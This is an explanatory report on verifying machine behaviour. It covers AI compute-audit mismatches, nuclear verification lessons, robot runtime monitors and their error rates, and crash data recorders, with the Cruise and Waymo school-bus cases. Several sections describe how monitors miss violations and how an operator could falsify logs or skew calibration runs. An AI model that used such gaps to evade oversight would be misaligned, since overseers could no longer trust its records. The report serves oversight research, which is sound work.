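A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the auditing software may have a bug. The verifier can't excuse every mismatch as a fault, because the operator could then cheat without being penalised, but if it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement won't last. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

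Suppose faults cause one in 10,000 honest checks to fail. With 11,000 checks a day, the verifier would get about 400 false mismatches a year, and chance would move that total up or down by about 20. Twenty real violations would not stand out in the annual total, so someone has to examine each mismatch.

An error that happened during the audit is easy to rule out, because it should disappear when the clusters repeat the computation. An error on the operator's own chip won't disappear, because the wrong answer is part of the record the operator has committed to, and from the auditing room it looks the same as a false declaration.

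Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a procedure in which the operator gradually discloses more until the parties can tell whether an error or cheating caused the anomaly. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps in the working paper. They would need to be acceptable to an honest operator, which might have to reveal secrets because of a bit flip.

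### Advice from nuclear verification

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both have experience with nuclear weapons policy, think that people working on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civilian nuclear programme to weapons. The other is arms control verification, in which states check each other under rules they have negotiated. Arms control methods vary widely. The INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, allowed very intrusive inspections, whereas the nuclear test ban relies on a network of remote sensors.

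Intrusive inspection can last for years. *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

Nuclear inspectors also had physical differences to measure. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable signal, because a model's weights don't show from the outside whether it would escalate a war. Cankaya's scheme could confirm that an approved model produced a given answer, but someone would still have to decide whether the model was safe to approve.

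Panda and McKeon warn against planning for the worst case. Cankaya's design does this by assuming that a government and all of its companies conspire to cheat. That assumption makes the design harder to defeat, but it also means the design needs guards, jammers and unannounced inspections that a government may refuse. Daley describes the same conflict, in which access that reassures one side can expose the other side's secrets. Better AI tools for analysing the data would increase both the reassurance and the exposure.

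Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and that the same will probably be true of AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governments should first learn to govern AI at home.

Daley's main example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

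## Monitors that watch a robot while it works

Roboticists build runtime monitors, programs that use sensor data to check a robot's behaviour while it is acting. The checks run during the work because a robot arm can injure somebody in less than a second, whereas a verifier can check a data centre's work weeks later. A monitor can stop the arm or warn somebody, and its results may also be evidence of what the robot did.

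Some monitors check a written rule, such as a minimum distance from people. Others learn from recordings what a failed task looks like. A monitor trained only to detect failed tasks can't be relied on to flag a robot that breaks the distance rule by passing 30 cm from a customer but still delivers the coffee.

### Scoring a written rule

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, makes rules about physical behaviour exact enough for a program to check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that it extends an older logic of true-or-false statements to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance. A rule compares a quantity with a threshold and specifies when the comparison must hold. "Always" means at every moment of a period, and "eventually" means at least once during it.

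Each rule has a robustness score, which measures by how much the robot kept or broke it. For the rule "always more than 0.5 m from a person", the score is

minimum over time of (distance − 0.5 m).

If a sensor reads 1.20, 0.83, 0.58 and 0.91 m as someone walks past, the score is 0.08 m. A positive score means the robot kept the rule, and a negative one means it broke it. One close approach breaks the rule, so the average distance, 0.88 m, doesn't matter. For an "eventually" rule, the score is the maximum instead of the minimum. If two rules must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two.

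Suppose each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1 m in either direction. The lowest true distance is then between 0.48 and 0.68 m, and the true score is between −0.02 and 0.18. The robot may have kept the rule or broken it, so the monitor must report "unknown". *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) describes a monitor that calculates with such ranges instead of single values. A sensor accurate to 0.05 m would have shown that the robot kept the rule, since the score would be at least 0.03. Averaging many readings could also reduce the error if it were random noise, but the person may be that close too briefly for the sensor to take many readings.

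The answer can also be "unknown" because the period isn't over. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) defines the verdicts true, false and unknown for a signal still in progress, and *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows how to compute the range of final scores still possible. Suppose that, with a perfect sensor, the café robot's score is 0.08 m three hours into an eight-hour shift. Its final score could be anywhere from 0.08 m down to −0.5 m, the score it would get if it touched somebody. The monitor can report a violation immediately, but it can't confirm compliance until the shift ends.

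### Errors that add up or cancel out

Calculating with ranges can exaggerate uncertainty. Subtracting a number from itself should give zero, but if the number could be anywhere from −10 to 10, a program that uses only the range gets −20 to 20. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, avoid this by giving each unknown error its own symbol, so that the program can identify the same error when it appears again. They also separate a sensor's fixed offset from the random error in each measurement.

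In one example, a warehouse robot on rails works out its position by adding up the distances it has moved. A fixed offset can make each measured distance wrong by up to 0.9 units, and random error can add up to another 0.1. After ten moves in the same direction, the calculated position could be off by up to 10 units. After five moves out and five back, the fixed offset cancels, and the position could be off by at most 1 unit. A program that tracked only the range of possible errors would not account for this cancellation and would give 10 units in both cases.

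A monitor with limited memory can't keep every past equation, so it may miss a violation that the complete record proves. Suppose a robot has to stay between the 1 m and 5 m marks, and its position sensor has a fixed offset of up to 0.1 m and no other error. A reading of 0.95 m is compatible with the rule only if the sensor reads at least 5 cm too low, and a later reading of 5.05 m only if it reads at least 5 cm too high. A fixed offset can't be both, so the robot must have left the permitted area at least once, although the record doesn't show at which end. Finkbeiner and colleagues give a similar case in which their online monitor raises no alarm, but an analysis of the whole record proves a violation.

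The online monitor avoids inconclusive verdicts by raising an alarm only if more than 65% of the possible range breaks the rule. In the café example, a tenth of the range from −0.02 to 0.18 is below zero, so the monitor would raise no alarm. This threshold may be reasonable for a robot that has to decide whether to keep moving, but the lack of an alarm doesn't prove to a verifier that the robot kept its distance.

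### Rules that can change

The rules for a robot may change after someone has built its monitor. A café might require the robot to keep a distance of half a metre during opening hours, but only to obey a speed limit at night. A neural network trained to score one of these rules from camera images would normally need retraining to score the other.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a network once to estimate a fixed set of quantities from images. A simple calculation then gives the score of any rule that combines them with "and" or "or". One version, the rolling monitor, estimates the current values of seven quantities, such as the free space in front of the vehicle, and stores them to judge rules about the recent past. The other, the semantic-basis monitor, directly estimates the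 lowest and highest values over several periods.

To allow for mistakes, the researchers compare the estimates with the true values in about 1,000 recorded episodes and choose a safety margin large enough to cover the error in 90% of cases. The monitor reports "safe" if the estimated score minus this margin is above zero, and "uncertain" otherwise. This method is called conformal prediction. Its guarantee holds only if new episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means they come from the same mix of situations.

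Hoxha and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated pedestrian crossing and on real traffic recorded by Waymo, redrawn as small images seen from above. These are the semantic-basis monitor's results on the Waymo data:

| Rule | Moments when it held | Moments certified safe | Violations certified safe | Moments certified safe under the stricter guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in front, over 0.1 seconds | 100% | 98.1% | none occurred | 70.7% |
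| Space in front, over 1.6 seconds | 100% | 85.5% | none occurred | 40.7% |
| One safety-critical rule, over 0.4 seconds | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| Three safety-critical rules together, over 0.4 seconds | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The ordinary guarantee applies to one randomly chosen moment in each episode. The stricter one requires the margin to cover the largest error in the episode, in 90% of episodes. Under the stricter guarantee, the monitor never certified a violation as safe, but it certified far fewer compliant moments.

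The third row shows why a 90% guarantee may not be enough for a verifier. The guarantee limits errors across all moments, but a verifier needs to know how often the monitor misses violations. Violations made up only 4% of all moments, so the guarantee held even though the monitor certified almost a third of violations as safe. The rolling monitor certified only 10.4% of violations of the same rule as safe, but it also certified fewer moments overall (71.9%).

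### Detecting failures without a written rule

Some failures are hard to describe as a rule about distances or speeds. Agia's Stanford thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents Sentinel, a monitor that uses two signs to detect failure. Agia and colleagues first published it in 2024.

The first sign is inconsistent planning. Many learned policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later on the right, it may be about to fail. But these policies choose partly at random among good options, so two plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time, measures how much their distribution has changed, and adds up the changes over the run. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

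A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to check whether the robot is making progress. The model receives video of the run, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o, the model used in the real-robot test, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Newer models may be faster, but a delay of several seconds would be too long to prevent a collision.

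In that test, a robot had to push a chair under a table. Agia used ten failed and ten successful runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among the plans at each moment | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Consistency of plans, without comparing distributions | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9.5 s |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
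| GPT-4o watching the video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel with both parts | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With so few runs, the true rates are uncertain. A monitor that catches only 75% of failures would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. The detection times count from the start of the run, so they don't show how quickly the monitor reacted after something went wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor would have a very short detection time but be useless if it immediately raised an alarm on every run.

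In simulated tasks where robots mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures, and Sentinel with both parts caught 93%. The vision-language model needed video for this. When Agia gave it a single image of robots closing a box, it flagged every successful run as a failure.

### Thresholds from successful runs

Monitors like Sentinel need an alarm threshold, and developers often set it using only successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest alarm score from 19 successful runs as the threshold. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run causes a false alarm is at most 5%.

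This argument works for any kind of score, but it needs enough runs. With ten runs, as in the chair test, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most one in 11, or about 9%. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of runs the developers might have recorded. With 19 runs, the threshold they get has about a one in seven chance of causing false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs.

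The guarantee may fail if conditions change or if each run depends on earlier ones, as *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. For example, a café robot's runs depend on earlier ones if its gripper gradually wears out. More importantly for a verifier, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia notes that guaranteeing that a monitor detects failures would also require data from failed runs, and those failures would have to resemble future ones.

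### RoboMonitor

Sentinel's consistency check needs access to the robot's plans, but the monitor in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) receives only the task instruction and camera images. From the last eight time steps, it estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete.

RoboMonitor first learned from 25 hours of unlabeled robot recordings, partly by predicting what the cameras would record next. The researchers then trained it on up to 100 runs in which people had marked the phases and failures. The four tasks were packing reels, inserting an electronic component, sorting tools in a simulator, and having a humanoid robot move a bin and pass an object between its arms.

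They compared it with other AI models on 66 new runs, using average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

| Monitor | Failure detection with 52 labelled runs | With 100 labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 45.9% | 72.0% |
| Robometer, a model that scores robots' progress | 59.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model | 46.4% | 61.0% |

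Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 reached 32.5% with only a few examples and no extra training. RoboMonitor was best at identifying the task's phase with either number of labelled runs, but was best at detecting failures only with the larger number.

The researchers then let RoboMonitor trigger recovery actions. In 40 trials of packing reels with a real robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12 failures. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either setting. These samples are also small, so 15 out of 18 is consistent with a true detection rate from 59% to 96%, and 40 trials without a false alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 7% per trial.

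Each judgement took 0.18 to 0.20 seconds, which is fast enough for the monitor to notice a dropped reel before the robot starts the next step. But an arm moving at two metres a second travels up to 40 cm in that time, so such a monitor couldn't by itself keep the arm half a metre from a person. Ajith and colleagues don't report the delay between the start of a failure and its detection.

Other recent results are more modest. *RAFAIL* (2026) monitors relationships that matter to the task, such as the position of the gripper relative to an object. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag.

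### Hidden people, contact force and slow harm

If a shelf hides part of the café floor from the camera, a monitor that treats the hidden area as empty may give a robot a good score when it is about to hit someone. A more cautious monitor would treat the area as possibly occupied. If the area began 0.4 m from the arm, the lowest possible score would be −0.1, and the verdict would be "unknown". In a crowded café, the verdict could be "unknown" for most of the day. Hoxha and colleagues' tests don't show how well a monitor works when part of the floor is hidden, because they used views from above.

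Joint sensors aren't affected by blocked views, but they may not show what happened to the object. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot and kept only runs that its own check had counted as successes, but 238 of 500 cube transfers and 159 of 500 peg insertions had failed. A detector that used the speeds of the arm joints caught 97% of the false successes in cube transfer but only 65% in peg insertion. One that used a camera image of the final position caught 99% and 94%. Bedi considers the figures for joint sensors too optimistic, since the simulator had no sensor noise and the differences in speed were around one part in a thousand.

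Adding force readings didn't noticeably improve the joint-sensor detector's ability to spot failed tasks. The experiment didn't test whether force readings help detect that the robot has hurt somebody. A force sensor may be essential for that, because in a camera image, a robot hand resting on someone's arm can look the same as one pressing down hard.

Signal temporal logic can express a force rule as easily as a distance rule. The score is the smallest value of the permitted force minus the measured force. Sensing the force is harder. A sensor in the robot's wrist may not register a blow from its elbow. Kojima and colleagues describe artificial skin that senses contact over more of the robot's surface. The readings also have to be frequent. If a hard knock lasts five milliseconds, a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second takes about five readings during it, while a camera at 30 frames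 a second will probably miss it.

Slow harm can escape a monitor that checks only short periods, even if every reading is accurate. If a robot nudges a shelf by one millimetre on each of 200 passes a day, the shelf moves 20 cm in a day and may end up blocking a fire exit. RoboMonitor judges eight time steps at a time, and the longest period in Hoxha and colleagues' Waymo tests was 1.6 seconds. A written rule can cover a whole day, but someone has to anticipate the problem to write it.

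The monitor's accuracy also depends on how it measures the movement. If it adds up 200 separate nudges, and each measurement has a fixed error of up to half a millimetre, the total could be wrong by 10 cm. Comparing the shelf's position at the end of the day with its position in the morning avoids this build-up.

### Unfamiliar settings

Learned monitors are least reliable in conditions missing from their training and calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE, an existing monitor that predicts failures from a policy's internal calculations. They tested it in settings with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. They also tested their own version, whose training and calibration include such variations.

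In one test on a real robot, SAFE's F1 score for detecting failures was 0.41, averaged over different thresholds. The improved version scored 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With a second policy on the same robot, SAFE scored 0.75 and the improved version 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Training on more varied conditions helped with both policies, but neither monitor was good enough to rely on with the first.

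In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 8 of 14 failures on a task with two cups. It caught all six attempts that failed at the second cup and none of the four that failed at the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

*EqC* (2026) argues against raising an alarm whenever the surroundings look unfamiliar, because a capable robot may handle a new scene without help, and failures also happen in familiar scenes, for example when an object slips. Agia's results support this, since three monitors that compared new images with familiar ones flagged every successful run in the unfamiliar box-closing tests. An engineer may want to avoid such needless interruptions, but a verifier should record "unknown" if the calibration no longer applies, even if the robot seems to be doing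 well.

### How independent the monitor is

A monitor that shares cameras with the robot can fail at the same time as the robot. Suppose a robot misjudges one in 100 close approaches, and its monitor misses one in ten of those errors. If their failures are unrelated, one approach in 1,000 goes wrong without an alarm. But if a blocked camera causes half of the robot's errors, the monitor misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, and the figure rises to about one in 180. A second camera on another wall would reduce this risk more than a second program analysing the same images.

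Shared training data can cause the same problem. RoboMonitor runs without using the robot's policy, but its 25 hours of unlabelled recordings came from policy development and included two of the four test tasks. If a robot and its monitor both learned from recordings without children, both might misjudge how a child will move. Kojima and colleagues also describe printed patterns that can mislead a robot's policy when they appear in the camera's view. The same patterns might mislead a monitor built on a similar vision model.

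SAFE and the consistency check in Sentinel depend even more on the operator, because they use internal calculations or plans that the operator's software has to supply. Like the tampering detectors that need a model's weights, such monitors mainly help an honest operator.

One clumsy run among 19 calibration runs can raise the threshold enough to hide later failures. The verifier should therefore choose the runs or watch the operator record them, as with Kimpson's reference recordings of GPUs.

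For the half-metre rule, a verifier could install its own cameras and computer and test them with a mannequin. If the monitor detected all of 299 staged violations, the verifier could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. Some violations would have to be staged in the narrow passage behind the shelf, and some during the busiest hour of the day. The monitor would also have to save the readings behind each verdict, as an event recorder does, so that people could check later whether an alarm was correct.

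## Records and independent witnesses after the fact

After a robot or vehicle hurts somebody, its operator usually has the most detailed record of what happened. The operator owns the cameras, joint sensors and control software, so an investigator may see only what the operator has kept and agrees to hand over. Even with a runtime monitor, which might have prevented the accident, the operator would still hold the evidence.

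### What on-board recorders keep

Aircraft carry flight data recorders so that investigators can find out why a plane crashed. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes fitting robots with an equivalent recorder, which would continuously log what the robot senses and what its software is doing.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends that a robot's data recorder store data such as sampled camera images, sound, the software's commands to the motors, and joint positions. The recorder should also store the robot's high-level decisions, so an investigator could compare them with what the robot did.

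*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open which data an ethical black box should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) made a first attempt at an answer in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a draft standard published for comment. The group has also tried out an investigation, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), by staging an accident with a volunteer wearing a powered frame. Other volunteers played the investigators, who interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the box's data. People may have noticed things that the machine's sensors missed.

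The EU already requires carmakers to fit event data recorders, which store readings such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. The UN rules for these recorders exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves within a lane on motorways, requires another device, the data storage system for automated driving. This device makes an entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. Each entry includes the date and a time accurate to within a second. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 36 metres in a second. The device also makes an entry when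 something triggers the event data recorder, and that entry can help an investigator date the recorder's readings.

These entries mainly show whether a person or the software was driving. They include no images and no list of the objects the sensors detected. An investigator could learn that an emergency manoeuvre began at 08:14:05, but not whether there was a child in the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working party agreed that the data could help settle who is liable, but that this wasn't the main purpose.

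A vehicle without a driver doesn't need a recorder to show who was driving, so the UN has been writing broader requirements for a new regulation on automated driving systems. Its vehicle forum endorsed guidance on the recorders in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on which data the next generation of recorders should store.

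From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require machines, including robots, to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years. If a machine's behaviour can evolve after it is sold, it must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep that data available for a year. Authorities may request both, but only to check that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. An injured customer couldn't use that provision to obtain the log.

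The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Those duties had not yet taken effect in November 2026, and they mostly don't apply directly to cars. The Act describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but doesn't specify which events a robot must log, so a company could probably comply without storing any camera images.

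### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet (six metres), according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was trying to pull over. A log of its decisions would therefore have recorded the wrong type of collision, but the car's video showed the dragging.

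Cruise had that video, which the regulators lacked. By Cruise's account, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. They included staff who briefed the city, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

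Luu writes in *cruise report*, a set of notes on the later investigation, that internet problems may have interfered with the video in all but one of the meetings. The state's motor vehicle department said the video it saw didn't include the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

The main public account of how Cruise handled its own evidence came from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired to investigate. The firm concluded that Cruise hadn't deliberately misled regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients included both companies and that its report didn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

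In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

The dispute was about how much of the video officials had seen, which digital signatures would not have resolved. Numbering the frames would not be enough either, because a clip that ends early has no gap in its numbers. A reporting rule would have to state how long footage must continue after a crash, for example until the car has parked and someone has switched it off. The regulator would also need its own copy, so that it could watch the video again without Cruise's internet connection.

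### Cameras on school buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras record cars that pass while the bus's stop sign is extended. The district installed them to catch human drivers, but the footage also became evidence about Waymo's robotaxis.

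After a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, the Austin school district searched its own footage and found similar violations that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, citing media reports as the reason in its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

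By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations. In one, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's lawyers complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the violations had happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. They demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, but Waymo refused.

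Waymo's own records partly account for the problem. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a bus, then drove on because their software determined that they might be in its way. Waymo traced this to an August software release that had changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Its own monitoring had found the first known case on 22 September. In the filing, Waymo acknowledges 12 citations related to the fault. This is fewer than the district's count of 19 violations, but the counts cover different periods, and Waymo's includes only cases it attributed to this fault.

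Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five violations after its letter may have involved cars still running the old software, but later violations can't have. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a parking lot, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24.

In one of the January cases, on the 12th, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the exchange in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Video from the bus cameras establishes that the Waymo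 car broke the law, but the cameras couldn't record the exchange with the remote worker. Without a record of that exchange, an investigator might have blamed the software for a person's mistake.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it was examining whether the recall had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin, at most eight of the first 24 violations happened after that, because the district already knew of 16 by 18 November. NHTSA's list therefore probably includes many incidents from later months or other cities.

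Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a citation only if software selects the footage, staff at a private company, BusPatrol, do not filter it out, and the district's police decide to issue one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. There may be no footage where buses lack such cameras, which is why Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the recorded cases are the "tip of an iceberg".

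The inquiry was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two unrelated recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over traffic directed by hand (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The Safety Board had opened its own investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

The counts don't show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses more often than human drivers do. By the time the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's share was about 0.3%, but a comparison would also require knowing how often Waymo cars and other cars met a stopped bus. Waymo probably knows its own number, but a bus camera that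 saves only violations can't supply it because it doesn't record the cars that stopped.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the Safety Board obtained footage from both the car and a school's surveillance camera (Land Line, 2026, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*). Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Investigators can check a claim like that with footage from a fixed camera that has a clear view, because the distance a car moves between frames depends on its speed. At 30 frames a second, that distance is about 25 cm at 17 mph and 9 cm at 6 mph.

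### Reconstructing motion from outside

Sound and radio recordings, like camera footage, can provide independent evidence of what a machine did. A motor's sound changes with its speed, and both the motor and its electronics emit radio waves. Most experiments with these signals come from computer security, where researchers wanted to catch sabotage or show that a spy could learn a factory's secrets.

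In 2017, Christian Bayens and colleagues used outside sensors to check 3D printers. A hacker could change the pattern inside a printed part so that it looked right but broke under load, and the printer's display might show nothing wrong. The researchers therefore recorded the sound of the machine and tracked its moving parts without relying on the printer's software or the computer controlling it. They compared these recordings with those of a good print. On three types of printer and one computer-controlled cutting machine, they reported detecting every faulty print while the machine was still working. They also scanned finished parts, and in one demonstration identified a badly printed knee implant.

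Such methods didn't get a perfect score in other tests. Sizhuang Liang and colleagues found in 2021 that printers don't repeat a job with exactly the same timing. The small delays build up until the recording of a good print no longer lines up with the reference recording. In their tests, with 302 normal and 200 sabotaged prints on two printers, earlier methods were between 50% and 88% accurate. A program that continually realigned the two recordings was 99% accurate.

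A robot that works near people is harder to check in this way because it rarely repeats a job exactly. If it waits for a customer to pass, there is no reference recording of that pause. Ryan Shah, Chuadhry Mujeeb Ahmed and Shishir Nagaraja instead trained programs to recognise separate movements and then whole tasks, such as packing an object. They published these results in 2022:

| What they recorded | Movements identified | Whole tasks identified |
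|---|---|---|
| Sound, with a smartphone | about 75% | about 62% |
| Radio emissions | at least 96% | nearly all |
| Encrypted network traffic | about 60%, and nearly all under realistic network conditions | similar |

Even when commands are encrypted, an observer can see the size and timing of the messages that carry them. In 2023, Cheng Tang and colleagues used those patterns to identify the actions of another robot arm with about 97% accuracy. Network traffic is less independent evidence than sound, however, because the operator's own computers produce it and could send convincing messages to a robot that isn't there.

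A verifier could use such a program to check an operator's log. Suppose the log lists 100 movements, and the operator has replaced ten of the entries with harmless ones. A microphone that identifies 75% of movements would match about 75 entries in an honest log, give or take four, and about 68 to 70 in the false one. That difference could easily be due to chance. A radio receiver that is right 96% of the time would match about 96 entries in the honest log, give or take two, and about 87 in the false one. It would expose the false log almost every time, if its errors are independent and it works as well in the café as in the laboratory.

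None of these experiments measured how far a robot was from a person. Sound and radio could show that an arm moved at 10:14, when the log lists it as switched off, but a verifier checking the half-metre rule would still need something that detects people.

### The people who are recorded too

A sensor that detects people also records them. The café's camera records customers who came only for coffee and staff who can't avoid it for a whole shift. A microphone close enough to hear a robot's motors will also pick up conversations. Others may want these recordings for different purposes. According to Bloomberg, police in San Francisco and Arizona had used search warrants to obtain footage from Waymo's cars by 2023. An employer could use a robot's safety video to time workers' breaks.

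Staff are easier to identify than customers, even when the recording is blurred. If only one person works behind the counter on Tuesday mornings, anyone with the rota can name the figure in the recording. Removing names and faces therefore protects staff much less than it protects a customer who visits once.

One remedy is to process the readings on site. A computer beside the microphone could turn the sound into a list of movements and then delete the recording, much as the auditing room in Cankaya's data-centre scheme releases only a verdict. But the verifier then has to trust that computer, and nobody can go back to the recording if the program was wrong. The parties could compromise by keeping the original recordings in a locked store for a few weeks in case someone disputes a verdict.

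Coarse sensors protect privacy by collecting less detail. A depth sensor measures how far away things are without taking an ordinary picture. If each of its points covers five centimetres, an adult is about 34 points tall and a head is three or four points wide, which is too few to recognise a face. The sensor can still show that the robot stayed a metre away. If the robot was 52 centimetres away, however, the verdict would be "unknown", so a café that wants this much privacy may have to make its robot keep a greater distance.

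EU rules call for event data recorders in cars to be protected against manipulation and for their data to be anonymised, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The record doesn't include the location, date or driver, so an owner has less to fear from it. But an investigator who receives the data without the car may be unable to tell which crash they describe.

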